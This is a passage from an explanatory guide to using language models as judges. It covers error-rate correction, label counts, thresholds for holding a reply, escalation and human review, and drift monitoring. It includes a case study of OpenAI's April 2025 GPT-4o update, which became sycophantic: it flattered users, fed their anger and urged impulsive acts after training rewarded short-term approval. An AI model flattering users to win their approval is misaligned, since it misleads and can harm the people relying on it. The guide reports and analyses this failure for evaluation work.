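Var(*t*) ≈ [ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *t*²·*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *t*)²·*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ ] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

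The three terms in the square brackets come to 0.00024 for the week's replies, 0.000225 for the sensitivity and 0.000525 for the specificity. Their sum is 0.00099, and dividing by 0.36 gives a variance of 0.00275. The standard error is the square root of that, about 0.052. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives an approximate 95 percent confidence interval from 0.40 to 0.60. (Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for modest samples, which hardly change this result.)

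About three quarters of the variance comes from the two terms for the labels, so judging more replies would do little for the estimate. Even with an unlimited number of replies, the interval would run from 0.41 to 0.59, whereas 400 labels of each kind would narrow it to between 0.43 and 0.57. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with Model A's error rates 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates. The corrected interval, which uses the labels, contained the true rate about 95 percent of the time, as it should. The interval computed from the raw pass rate alone nearly always missed it, except at a few of the true rates.

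Whoever decides how many labels to pay for should answer for the claims the company bases on them. Suppose the head of operations approves 200 labels and then wants to announce that the chatbot has improved from 50 to 55 percent. That is too few labels to support the claim, and the engineer should tell her so before she announces it. If he also told her what a narrower confidence interval would cost, she can hardly blame him for the width of the one she has.

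The next labels should mostly go to bad replies, since uncertainty about specificity contributes more than twice as much variance as uncertainty about sensitivity. If only one draft in twenty is bad, staff must read about 2,000 drafts to collect 100 bad ones. Taking them only from drafts the judge has already failed would save time, but it would make the judge's measured specificity 100 percent, however many bad replies it passes.

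The staff could instead label 200 of the week's replies chosen at random and not use the judge. In this example that would give an interval from 0.43 to 0.57, narrower than the corrected one. Lee and colleagues work out the condition under which using a judge gives a better estimate than labels alone. When half of the items are good and a judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones, it must be right more than about 85 percent of the time for the corrected estimate to beat one made from the same number of labels without the judge. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met their condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, where its task seems to have been easier.

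The company still needs a judge, because it has to decide about every draft before sending it. It can also reuse its 200 labels next week, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

### When the correction fails

The correction fails when *s* + *c* = 1. Such a judge passes good and bad replies at the same rate, so its pass rate gives no information about *t*, and the formula divides by zero. When *s* + *c* is just above 1, the formula works, but the interval is so wide that the estimate has little value.

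A more likely failure is that *s* or *c* has changed since the company measured them, which can happen even if the model stays the same. In the test sample, 40 percent of the bad replies concerned returns, and Model A caught few of those. Suppose that share rises to 60 percent after Christmas. The specificity then falls from 0.70 to 0.60, because more of the bad replies are of the kind the judge usually misses. If half of the drafts are still good, the judge passes 450 good ones and 200 bad ones, and the observed rate rises to 0.65. Applying the old correction gives 0.58. The company concludes that its chatbot has improved by eight points, when customers are receiving 50 more bad replies a week. Buying more labels from before Christmas would not fix the error and would make the company more confident in the wrong estimate.

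Lee and colleagues suggest dividing the items into groups, measuring and correcting for the judge's errors in each group, and then averaging the results. This would deal with the Christmas problem, since the company knows which questions concern returns. It would not help if the supplier changed the model, which is one reason to repeat the measurement.

The correction still works when *t* itself changes. The company can measure *s* and *c* on a sample that is half bad and use them in a week when only a tenth of the drafts are bad, as long as the bad drafts are of the same kind. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues kept the true rate at 0.50 and varied the share of good items in the labeled sample from 0.25 to 0.75. The other estimators they compared became biased whenever that share differed from the true rate.

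In a comparison of two chatbots, the judge may catch one's mistakes more reliably than the other's. A single pair of error rates for the judge will then be wrong for at least one of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses the same calibration for different chatbots justify doing so. Even a modest bias that remains after calibration can put the wrong chatbot ahead when the two are nearly tied.

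All of this depends on the reference labels being correct. If the staff were wrong as often as DoorDash's raters seem to have been, the formula would estimate the share of replies that careless staff would pass.

### The same model on different tasks

A test result shows how a model performs on a particular task, not in general. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared human scores with those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 customer-service conversations with AI voice agents, about half from retail and half from telecoms. The people and models used the same definition of each quality they scored.

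The human and AI averages were fairly close for efficiency, meaning roughly whether the agent wasted the customer's turns. In telecoms, the human average was between 0.83 and 0.97 times the judge's. For safety around irreversible actions, the human averages were four to six times the judges' in telecoms and 1.2 to 1.8 times in retail. Singh and colleagues interpret the telecoms gap as people recording far more safety events than the models did. The judges gave much higher scores than the people did on whether the agent achieved the customer's goal after mishearing something. The newer model, GPT-5, came slightly closer to the human scores on some qualities in telecoms, but GPT-4.1 was slightly closer on safety.

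These are ratios of averages, so a judge could match the human average for efficiency while disagreeing with people about most individual conversations, if its errors balanced out. The bad results are more informative, because averages that differ by a factor of five cannot come from verdicts that mostly agree. A company that tested one of these judges on efficiency and then trusted it on safety would make a serious mistake.

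Essays raise a similar problem, because a judge that is adequate for feedback may be unfit to decide a degree. OpRaise had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 essays by 125 students at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan. According to the project's own summary, ai@cam's *AI in University Assessment*, the share of essays for which the AI mark fell in the same degree band as the lecturer's ranged from 35 percent at Manchester Metropolitan to 63 percent at Cambridge. The difference may come from the kind of work supplied rather than from the universities themselves. Student Voice AI's *Cambridge AI marking study finds gaps in agreement with human grades* (2026) notes that Cambridge supplied work written under supervision, Manchester Metropolitan supplied coursework and Nottingham supplied a mixture.

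The models pulled marks toward the middle. 24 Канал reports that an essay that a lecturer had given 75 typically received a few points less, and one given 50 a few points more. British universities generally award a first for 70 or above, so a student whose mark drops from 72 to 69 loses a first. The researchers found that the AI marks were least accurate around the boundaries between classes and between pass and fail, where mistakes do the most damage.

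In a separate study that found the same compression, Smith, Shore, Francis and co-authors had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 bioscience essays against seven criteria. Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in higher education* reports that the overall marks were relatively similar to human ones, but that the differences on particular criteria and essays were much larger. On one essay the gap was 40 marks. A university that checked only the average mark could easily miss these differences.

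A university could undo perfectly regular compression by stretching the marks back out, but this would also enlarge every random error, and it couldn't correct the order if the judge ranked a weak essay above a strong one. Lee and colleagues show that their correction extends to several grades, using a table of how often the judge confuses each grade with every other. In a simulation of 1,000 conference papers, a judge biased toward the middle rated about 312 papers "weak accept" when the true number was 250, and the correction brought the estimate down to about 265. This would help a dean who wants to know how many firsts a department deserves, but it wouldn't show whether a particular student with 69 deserved one.

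Repeating the test or asking another model would give false reassurance here. The University of Cambridge reports that the models gave the same or similar marks when they saw an essay again, and that their marks were much closer to one another than to those of the human markers. An examiner who saw three AI marks of 64, 65 and 65 might reasonably feel sure of the result, even though the lecturer might have given 74.

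### When the experts disagree

To interpret an agreement of 63 percent between a model and a lecturer, we need to know how often two lecturers would agree. Li and colleagues collected some such comparisons from medicine. HealthBench, a test of AI answers to medical questions, involved 262 physicians. Their agreement with one another ranged from 0.569 to 0.730 on macro F1, a score that averages performance over the possible verdicts and reaches 1 when all the verdicts match. The model's agreement with the physicians ranged from 0.572 to 0.706. In MedHELM, another medical benchmark, clinicians agreed with one another at an intraclass correlation of 0.43, and a panel of models agreed with clinicians at 0.47.

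The figures alone don't establish that these judges are as good as doctors. Low agreement among doctors limits how closely any judge can match them, so a result near that limit may mean that the judge is excellent or merely that the task is hard to score. A panel of judges may also agree with clinicians more closely than the clinicians agree with one another because averaging several scores removes some noise, even if the panel has no more medical knowledge than the clinicians.

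Very different judges can also have the same agreement score. Suppose three experts label 100 replies. They are unanimous on 70 and split two to one on the other 30. Two judges each match the majority on 85 replies. The first matches it on all 70 unanimous replies but only half of the split ones, which is no better than a coin toss, though at least one expert agrees with it every time. The second matches the majority on every split reply but gets 15 of the unanimous ones wrong. Most people would much prefer the first judge, but neither raw agreement nor the human baseline would distinguish it from the second.

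Li and colleagues recommend that researchers report how well the experts agree before reporting how well the judge does, and that they show persistent disagreement as uncertainty in published results. This is good advice, and it requires the company to keep each person's label as well as the majority's. The voice-agent study illustrates the benefit. Its three annotators differed widely in how many turns they thought an agent needed to recover from an error, with averages of 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0 in one set of telecoms conversations. If a judge differs from one of them on that measure, the cause may just be a different interpretation of an unclear definition. On safety in telecoms, all three annotators gave high scores and both models gave low ones, so disagreement among the annotators cannot explain the gap.

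Separating the two cases also helps decide who should explain a bad result. If the judge was given the criterion and the policy but still fails replies that every expert would pass, the engineer has to explain why. If it errs only where the experts disagree, a better model may not help. The product manager then has to make the criterion clearer, or accept that the question is open and send such replies to a member of staff.

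## Deciding what a verdict controls

The engineer can tell the head of operations how often Model A is wrong, but the head of operations decides how its verdicts are used. She could reduce their control by showing them to staff as suggestions, or increase it by using them to train the chatbot. Since she chooses the use, she has to answer for whether the evidence about the judge is good enough for it.

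### Four uses of one judge

Suppose Model A wrongly passes the draft promising a refund for the forty-day-old kettle. If its verdict is only advice, a staff member sees "pass" beside the draft and decides for herself, so she can still catch the mistake. If the verdict works as a gate, nobody reads the draft before the customer receives it.

A gate can also block the release of a whole product. The engineers might have a new version of the chatbot answer 1,000 old questions and release it only if the judge passes at least 900 of the answers. A single wrong verdict then hardly matters, but a tendency to pass bad replies about returns matters a great deal, because the released version will answer every customer.

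When the verdict is a reward signal, the engineer's test results soon go out of date. He measured Model A on the replies the chatbot was writing at the time. Training makes bad replies more common if the judge misses them, so the share of bad replies it catches is likely to fall as training goes on.

The verdict may also be the final decision about a person, as when an employer's system rejects an application or a scoring engine marks a state exam in Texas. These mistakes can be hard to discover, because an employer finds out about the bad candidates it hired but not about the good ones it turned away. An applicant also needs her own verdict to be right, however accurate the system is on average, or at least a way to have a person review it.

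Sometimes a judge's verdict doesn't control the system's decision. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), an audit of a system that uses language models to look for illicit cryptocurrency transactions, examines whether the verdict causes the decision. A fixed rule often uses the same number that biases the judge, so a biased judge and a rule that overrides it can lead to the same decision. If the kettle company also had a rule that held every reply mentioning a refund, Model A's verdict on the kettle would change nothing, and a better model wouldn't help. The head of operations can check whether the verdicts matter by reversing some in a test and seeing whether the system's action changes.

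### When to hold an item

Some judges give a probability that an item is bad, and the company has to choose the probability at which it will hold the item back. Call the probability *p*, the cost of holding a good item C_hold, and the cost of releasing a bad one C_miss. Correct decisions count as free. (Someone has to put a bad reply right sooner or later, so that work is not a cost of holding it.)

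Releasing the item has an expected cost of *p*·C_miss, and holding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)·C_hold. Holding is therefore cheaper when

*p*·C_miss > (1 − *p*)·C_hold

Collecting the terms in *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > C_hold / (C_hold + C_miss)

Suppose holding a good reply costs $1 in staff time and delay, while releasing a bad one costs $9 in refunds and lost business. The threshold is then 10 percent, so the company should hold a reply with a 15 percent chance of being bad, even though it is probably fine.

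The rule also works for a judge that only passes or fails items, if the company knows what share of the passed items are bad. In Model A's first week, 150 of the 600 replies it passed were bad, or 25 percent, well above the threshold. Releasing the 600 costs 150 × $9, or $1,350, while holding them would cost $450 for the 450 good ones. At these costs Model A is not fit to release replies unsupervised, and neither is Model B, since one in eight of the replies it passed would be bad. But if the chatbot improved until 90 percent of its drafts were good, and Model A's error rates stayed the same, only 30 of the 840 replies Model A passed would be bad, or under 4 percent, and it would make sense to use Model A as a gate.

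This assumes that *p* is right. Suppose the judge gives each of 100 replies a 5 percent chance of being bad. The company releases them because it expects five bad replies, which would cost $45, while holding all 100 would cost $95. If 20 are in fact bad, releasing them costs $180 and holding them would have cost $80, so the company followed the rule and still made the worse choice. To find this out in advance, staff need to label a sample of replies that the judge rated near 5 percent and count the bad ones.

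No test can establish the costs, though, because setting them is a value judgment. The model's supplier is in no position to make that judgment because it doesn't know whether a bad reply will lose a customer the price of a kettle or tell her that a scorched plug is safe to use. The $9 above covers only the company's losses. An employer with 300 other applicants loses almost nothing by turning away a good one, but the applicant may lose a job. An employer that counts only its own losses will set a low threshold and reject many good people, even with correct arithmetic.

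Every threshold implies a ratio between the harm of holding a good item and the harm of releasing a bad one, even if nobody can quantify some of these harms. A cutoff of 0.5 implies that the two are equally bad. A deployer who leaves a default of 0.5 in place has accepted that ratio, whether or not she has thought about it.

### Sending the doubtful cases to a person

A company that cannot pay people to read everything may send them only the verdicts that the judge is unsure of. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) estimates a judge's confidence in each verdict and accepts the verdict only if the confidence is high enough to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people. Cheap models judge first, and stronger ones take the cases that remain uncertain. On a subset of Chatbot Arena where GPT-4 almost never reached 80 percent agreement with people, this method guaranteed more than 80 percent agreement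 while deciding almost 80 percent of the comparisons. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) first draws up a shortlist that very probably contains the response people would prefer. It then picks one response only if it can certify the choice as reliable, and otherwise abstains or escalates.

These methods are better than trusting every verdict. But a guarantee of 80 percent agreement still allows up to one in five accepted verdicts to be wrong, and no person will see those errors. The kettle reply could easily be one of them, since a judge without the returns policy may well pass it with high confidence.

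In *Edit Recommendation* (2026), models tried to predict the edits a user would ask for, and a judge decided by three votes whether each prediction matched the user's real request. A human annotator, who could not see the verdicts, checked 100 of them and agreed with 93. The three votes were unanimous on 96 of the 100, including about five of the seven that the annotator disagreed with. A reviewer who received only the four split votes would therefore have missed about five of the seven errors.

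Seven errors are too few to give a reliable rate, and three votes are a crude measure of confidence. We should still expect this pattern when a judge is confident about nearly everything, because a small error rate on 96 items can easily produce more errors than a large one on four. To find errors among the confident verdicts, someone has to check a random sample of them too.

### Whether reviewers correct the judge

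Organizations often add a human reviewer as a safeguard. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) notes that people increasingly regard human involvement as necessary where automated decisions carry risks such as bias and misclassification. This safeguard works only if reviewers notice the errors and reject them.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment with 410 online workers. In the main part, five people labeled each of 200 quotations from conversations about Covid vaccination in New York, choosing from a list of themes, and a label counted if three of the five chose it. One group worked unaided. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as options already highlighted on the form. The majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40 percent without suggestions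 and by 81 to 87 percent with them. The suggestions saved no time but made people more confident in their work.

The workers may sometimes have been right to accept a suggestion, because GPT-4 could have noticed a theme they had missed. The quotations were open to interpretation, and the workers were not experts. The effect on reference labels is more worrying. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A company that shows reviewers the judge's verdicts and then tests the judge against the reviewers' decisions will overrate the judge in the same way.

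In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, so choosing a better system seems to have helped more than having a person check a worse one. The Commission's summary, by EU Policy Lab (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

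Other studies are more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, an AI system's shortlists scored at most 0.699 on a measure where higher is fairer. The score was 0.791 after recruiters chose among the recommendations, and 0.813 when recruiters ignored them and searched for themselves. Recruiters who chose among the recommendations removed some but not all of the bias the system had introduced.

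Judges in criminal courts often reject algorithmic advice. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, judges in one trial followed a risk-assessment tool 70 percent of the time, and several other studies found frequent overrides. In a laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. An override can replace a right answer with a wrong one. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, participants predicted better with advice than without it but did worse than the algorithm alone.

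So reviewers sometimes overrule the judge, and they are sometimes wrong when they do. The company has to measure what its own staff do. It can ask them to record a verdict before they see the judge's, which also produces usable reference labels. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes a "rubber-stamp effect," in which tired reviewers drift into passive agreement, and suggests inserting deliberately wrong labels to see whether anyone notices. If the head of operations plants ten wrong passes in a week's drafts and the staff catch two, she should stop counting the review as a safeguard.

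Giving the job to a second AI system doesn't remove the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change a judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence. Telling a model to ignore such a claim may not help either. *Who Makes the Decision?* cites work by Lou and Sun in which instructions to ignore a misleading number did not remove its effect.

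### The moral crumple zone

If a reviewer approves the kettle reply, people may blame her because she was the last person who could have stopped it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when a system she had limited control over fails, and this protects the technology's reputation.

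In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and part of the core melted. Headlines blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator. The operators had to infer its level from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

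In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misidentified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for almost twenty minutes when it alerted its safety driver, 0.2 seconds before the collision. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

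Elish does not claim that operators are blameless. The Uber driver was looking down, possibly at her phone. Elish's evidence is a handful of famous accidents and the press coverage of them, so we can't infer from it how common moral crumple zones are. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, where the press blamed the machine. Its operators could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and investigators had already blamed the manufacturer by the time the public heard of the accidents.

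It is fair to blame a reviewer only if she has enough time to check the verdict. If one employee has four hours a week to confirm the 600 replies that Model A passes, she has 24 seconds for each. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, unaided workers took about 54 seconds to label a short quotation. Comparing a reply with the returns policy and the order record might take two minutes, or 20 hours a week for all 600.

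The reviewer also needs to see the policy, the order record and the criterion, and to know that Model A misses most bad replies about returns. She needs the authority to hold a reply without asking permission or losing a bonus for slowing the queue. A head of operations who has provided none of this is more to blame for the kettle reply than the reviewer is. But if the reviewer has all of it and approves drafts unread, she deserves blame, though others may share it.

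### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, went wrong both in training and in the decision to release it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fairly full account. OpenAI trains the model with reward signals for things such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but users sometimes favor responses that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI used "sycophancy" to mean flattery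 as well as validating users' doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

Before launch, the new version generally did well in offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of questions. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a new version and the company compares their reactions, and those users seemed to like it. However, some expert testers who talked to the model said that it felt "slightly off." OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so it had to decide whether to withhold the update based only on the testers' impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

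The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which it spread over about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

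OpenAI then promised to approve the model's behavior explicitly before each launch. Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, give more weight to testers' judgment, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

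### Three separate errors

The specification error was in what the training rewarded. The thumbs-up signal rewarded the model for pleasing a user in the moment, even though OpenAI's published standard for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

The measurement error was that the evaluations could not detect the fault. The A/B tests were especially unsuitable because, like the new reward signal, they relied on what users liked, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well on both. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that users preferred this version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. They also note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation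 in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one too.

The deployment error was to let these results outweigh the testers' judgment. The software developer Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), thought this was the biggest mistake. Good results on tests that don't measure sycophancy are little evidence that a model isn't sycophantic. The threshold rule supports the same conclusion. Holding the update would only have delayed it, while releasing a bad one exposed a service with 500 million weekly users. If releasing a bad update was nine times as bad as delaying a good one, a probability of just over 10 percent that the update was bad would have been enough to hold it.

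In OpenAI's defense, a vague feeling that a model is off is weak evidence, and a company that stopped for every such feeling would release very little. But accounts differ on how vague the warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the people who approved the launch had much less excuse. In its account, OpenAI says only that "we" decided. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but not that he made the final decision.

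### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

The rollback was only a partial remedy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included the March version the company had just restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

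The evidence of progress on sycophancy itself is better. OpenAI had already been working on tests for sycophancy, and after April it concluded that it urgently needed them. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. That October, Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared it with GPT-4o. The director of the Stanford lab said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, although it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

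But the commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and warned employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. The goal doesn't break any of the promises, but it gives the people who approve launches a reason to trust the same figures they had wrongly relied on in April.

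OpenAI also found GPT-4o hard to withdraw. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that the company removed the model when GPT-5 arrived, then restored it after users protested. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* adds that only paying subscribers got it back. Some users valued it deeply, and one told reporters that it had talked him out of suicide. OpenAI retired the model on February 13, 2026, citing low use. According to Mint's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, officials had said in internal meetings that they found its potential for harm difficult to contain. By then a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and a killing involving ChatGPT users. Those suits contain allegations, not findings, and concern much more than one weekend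 in April.

A less sycophantic model is evidence that OpenAI improved its tests or its training, but it doesn't show whether a tester's doubts can now stop a launch when the figures look good, which was the most important promise. To judge that, an outsider would need the records of particular launch decisions, including testers' warnings and the replies they received. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026) reports that eight states have since sued the company over ChatGPT's safety, and those cases may make some of the launch records public.

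## Detecting drift

OpenAI could see within days that its updated chatbot was misbehaving. It is harder to notice when an automated judge starts making errors, because few people read its individual verdicts and most see only a weekly or monthly percentage.

Suppose that by autumn the engineer at the kettle company has replaced Model A with a better judge. Each month, staff label a random sample of drafts without seeing the judge's verdicts. In September the judge agreed with them on 90 percent of the drafts, and in October on 85 percent. If the fall isn't just chance, it has four possible causes:

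- The supplier changed the judge model, which now passes vague promises that it used to fail.
- Somebody changed the instructions. A colleague shortened the prompt to save money and left out the rule about delivery dates.
- The drafts changed. More customers are asking about returns, where the judge has always made most of its mistakes.
- The human standard changed. After some complaints, staff began to fail replies that refuse a refund without offering an alternative, but nobody added this to the criterion.

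The chart looks the same in all four cases, but the remedies are different. If the staff's standard has changed and the engineer replaces the model, the new model will probably disagree with the staff just as often.

### Three tests

The engineer should start with the anchor set, a fixed collection of old drafts that staff have already labeled. He has the judge assess them again and compares its verdicts with September's. The drafts and labels are the same, so a difference beyond the usual noise means the model, its instructions or its settings have changed. To find out which, he runs the anchors again with September's instructions, if the company kept them. If the old verdicts return, the instructions caused the change, and if they don't, he should suspect the model.

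The anchors should go through the same system as live drafts, since a separate test program would miss problems such as a new setting that cuts off long replies. Each anchor also needs to include the returns policy that applied when staff labeled it. Otherwise a deliberate policy change will look like a fault in the judge.

Next, he needs new reference labels on a random sample of current drafts, broken down by subject. The monthly labels may be enough, though he will probably need more. Customer complaints can't replace these labels, because customers seldom complain about a refund they should not have received.

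Finally, staff relabel some of the old drafts without seeing the old labels. If they now fail drafts they passed in the spring, their standard has moved. People are never perfectly consistent, so the company also needs to know how often the same staff contradict themselves within a week or two.

| Judge on the anchors | Judge and staff on current drafts | Staff on old drafts | Likely cause | Who must act |
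|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts changed, even with the old instructions | Usually agree less | Same labels | Judge model | Engineer, who retests the model and questions the supplier |
| Verdicts changed, but the old instructions restore them | Usually agree less | Same labels | Instructions | Product manager, with whoever made the edit |
| Steady | Agree less, mainly on new or newly common kinds of draft | Same labels | Items | Engineer, who retests the judge on those drafts, and head of operations, who decides whether it may still release them |
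| Steady | Agree less | Labels changed | Human standard | Product manager, who decides which standard is right |
| Steady | Agree as before, but the pass rate moved | Same labels | Better or worse drafts, with no drift in the judge | Whoever runs the chatbot |

Two causes can occur together, so the engineer should complete all three tests even if the first finds something. In the fourth case, the staff may have noticed something the criterion lacks, or they may have slipped into a habit the company doesn't want, so the product manager shouldn't assume they are right.

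### How many labels a check needs

Before looking for a cause, the engineer should ask whether 90 and 85 percent are far enough apart to rule out chance. Call the two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. The number of labels needed in each of two independent samples is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, counting changes in either direction, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real change of this size at 80 percent. The result is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 labels in each sample. At two minutes a draft, that is nearly 23 hours of labeling a month.

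With smaller samples, the company could detect only larger falls. With 200 labels in each sample, it could reliably detect a fall from 90 to 80 percent. With 100 in each, it could detect a fall of about 15 points, or about 13 if it tested only for falls.

A monthly check of 50 drafts may satisfy a policy that requires the company to "validate the judge monthly," but it is unlikely to catch a small decline. If the company compares two samples of 50, it has about an 11 percent chance of noticing that the judge's agreement with staff has fallen from 90 to 85 percent. Its chances are somewhat better if it already knows the 90 percent figure precisely and raises an alarm whenever the judge and staff disagree on ten or more of the 50. An unchanged judge would set off that alarm about one month in forty. A judge at 85 percent would do so about one month in five, so the drift would last nearly five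 months on average before the alarm went off.

The small check would still catch a fall to 70 percent in the first month about 96 percent of the time. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends test sets of 50 to 200 cases, on the grounds that they are small enough to run after every change and large enough to detect deterioration with statistical confidence. Sets of that size can reliably detect a collapse, but not a five-point fall between separate samples.

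Rerunning the anchors needs fewer items because it compares the judge with itself on the same drafts. With two fresh samples, part of any difference arises because one month's drafts happened to be harder. Let *b* be the share of anchors on which the judge went from right to wrong, *c* the share on which it went from wrong to right, and *d* = *b* − *c* the net fall. The number of anchors needed is about

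*n* = 7.85 × (*b* + *c* − *d*²) / *d*²

If the judge's verdicts change from right to wrong on 6 percent of the anchors and from wrong to right on 1 percent, its agreement with the staff's labels falls by five points, and about 210 anchors are enough to detect the drop. If those figures are 10 percent and 5 percent, the drop is the same, but the company needs about 460 anchors. Staff label the anchors only once, so each later run costs only the judge's fee.

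### Noise and control limits

A language model may give different verdicts on the same item in different runs. To measure this noise, the engineer can run the anchor set several times in a week when nothing has changed. The engineer can then set control limits, the bounds within which results should normally stay, commonly at three standard deviations either side of the average. If the judge agrees with the labels on an average of 180 of 200 anchors, with a standard deviation of 2 between runs, the limits are 174 and 186.

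If a judge's agreement falls to 170, the count will nearly always cross the lower limit. With a fresh sample of 200 drafts each month, by contrast, the count would vary with a standard deviation of about 4.2 even if the judge were steady. The lower limit would then be about 167, so a result of 170 would not raise an alarm.

Frequent checking also increases the risk of false alarms. If each monthly check has a 2.5 percent risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one over a year is about 26 percent. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li (2026; not the Chenyu Li who led the medical review) tested a more extreme practice, which he calls the industry default, of repeating a standard test after every new anchor verdict. He simulated streams of 1,200 items from two human-rated collections, one of chatbot replies and one of summaries. Among streams in which nothing had changed, the test raised false alarms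 on 75 percent of the reply streams and 67 percent of the summary streams.

Li's alternative treats monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes part of it on each rescored anchor. If the judge is unchanged, the bets are fair, so the chance that the money ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1 in 100, however often anyone checks. For the replies, Li ran ten series of bets, one for a rise and one for a fall in each of five qualities, so the overall risk of a false alarm was at most 10 percent. In the simulation, 2 of 60 unchanged streams set off an alarm.

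Even a good statistical method needs enough anchors. To imitate an unannounced update, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash a quarter of the way through each stream. This moved the average scores by at most about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchors and one rescore after every 20 items, the monitor detected the switch in only 7 percent of runs. That schedule allowed about 45 rescores after the switch, roughly as many as the monthly check of 50. With 200 anchors and one rescore after every 5 items, the monitor detected the switch in every run on the replies and 83 percent of runs on the summaries.

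Too few anchors can also lead a company to blame the wrong team. When Li made the judge abruptly harsher, the sparse schedule was so slow to detect the change that an alarm about the product usually came first. The monitor wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the replies. A company can avoid this mistake by rerunning its whole anchor set as soon as the product seems to have worsened, before anyone starts repairing it.

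### When the supplier changes the model

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave an early demonstration of drift in hosted models by querying GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) recounts that they found large differences between the two months in how the same model handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it had updated the models.

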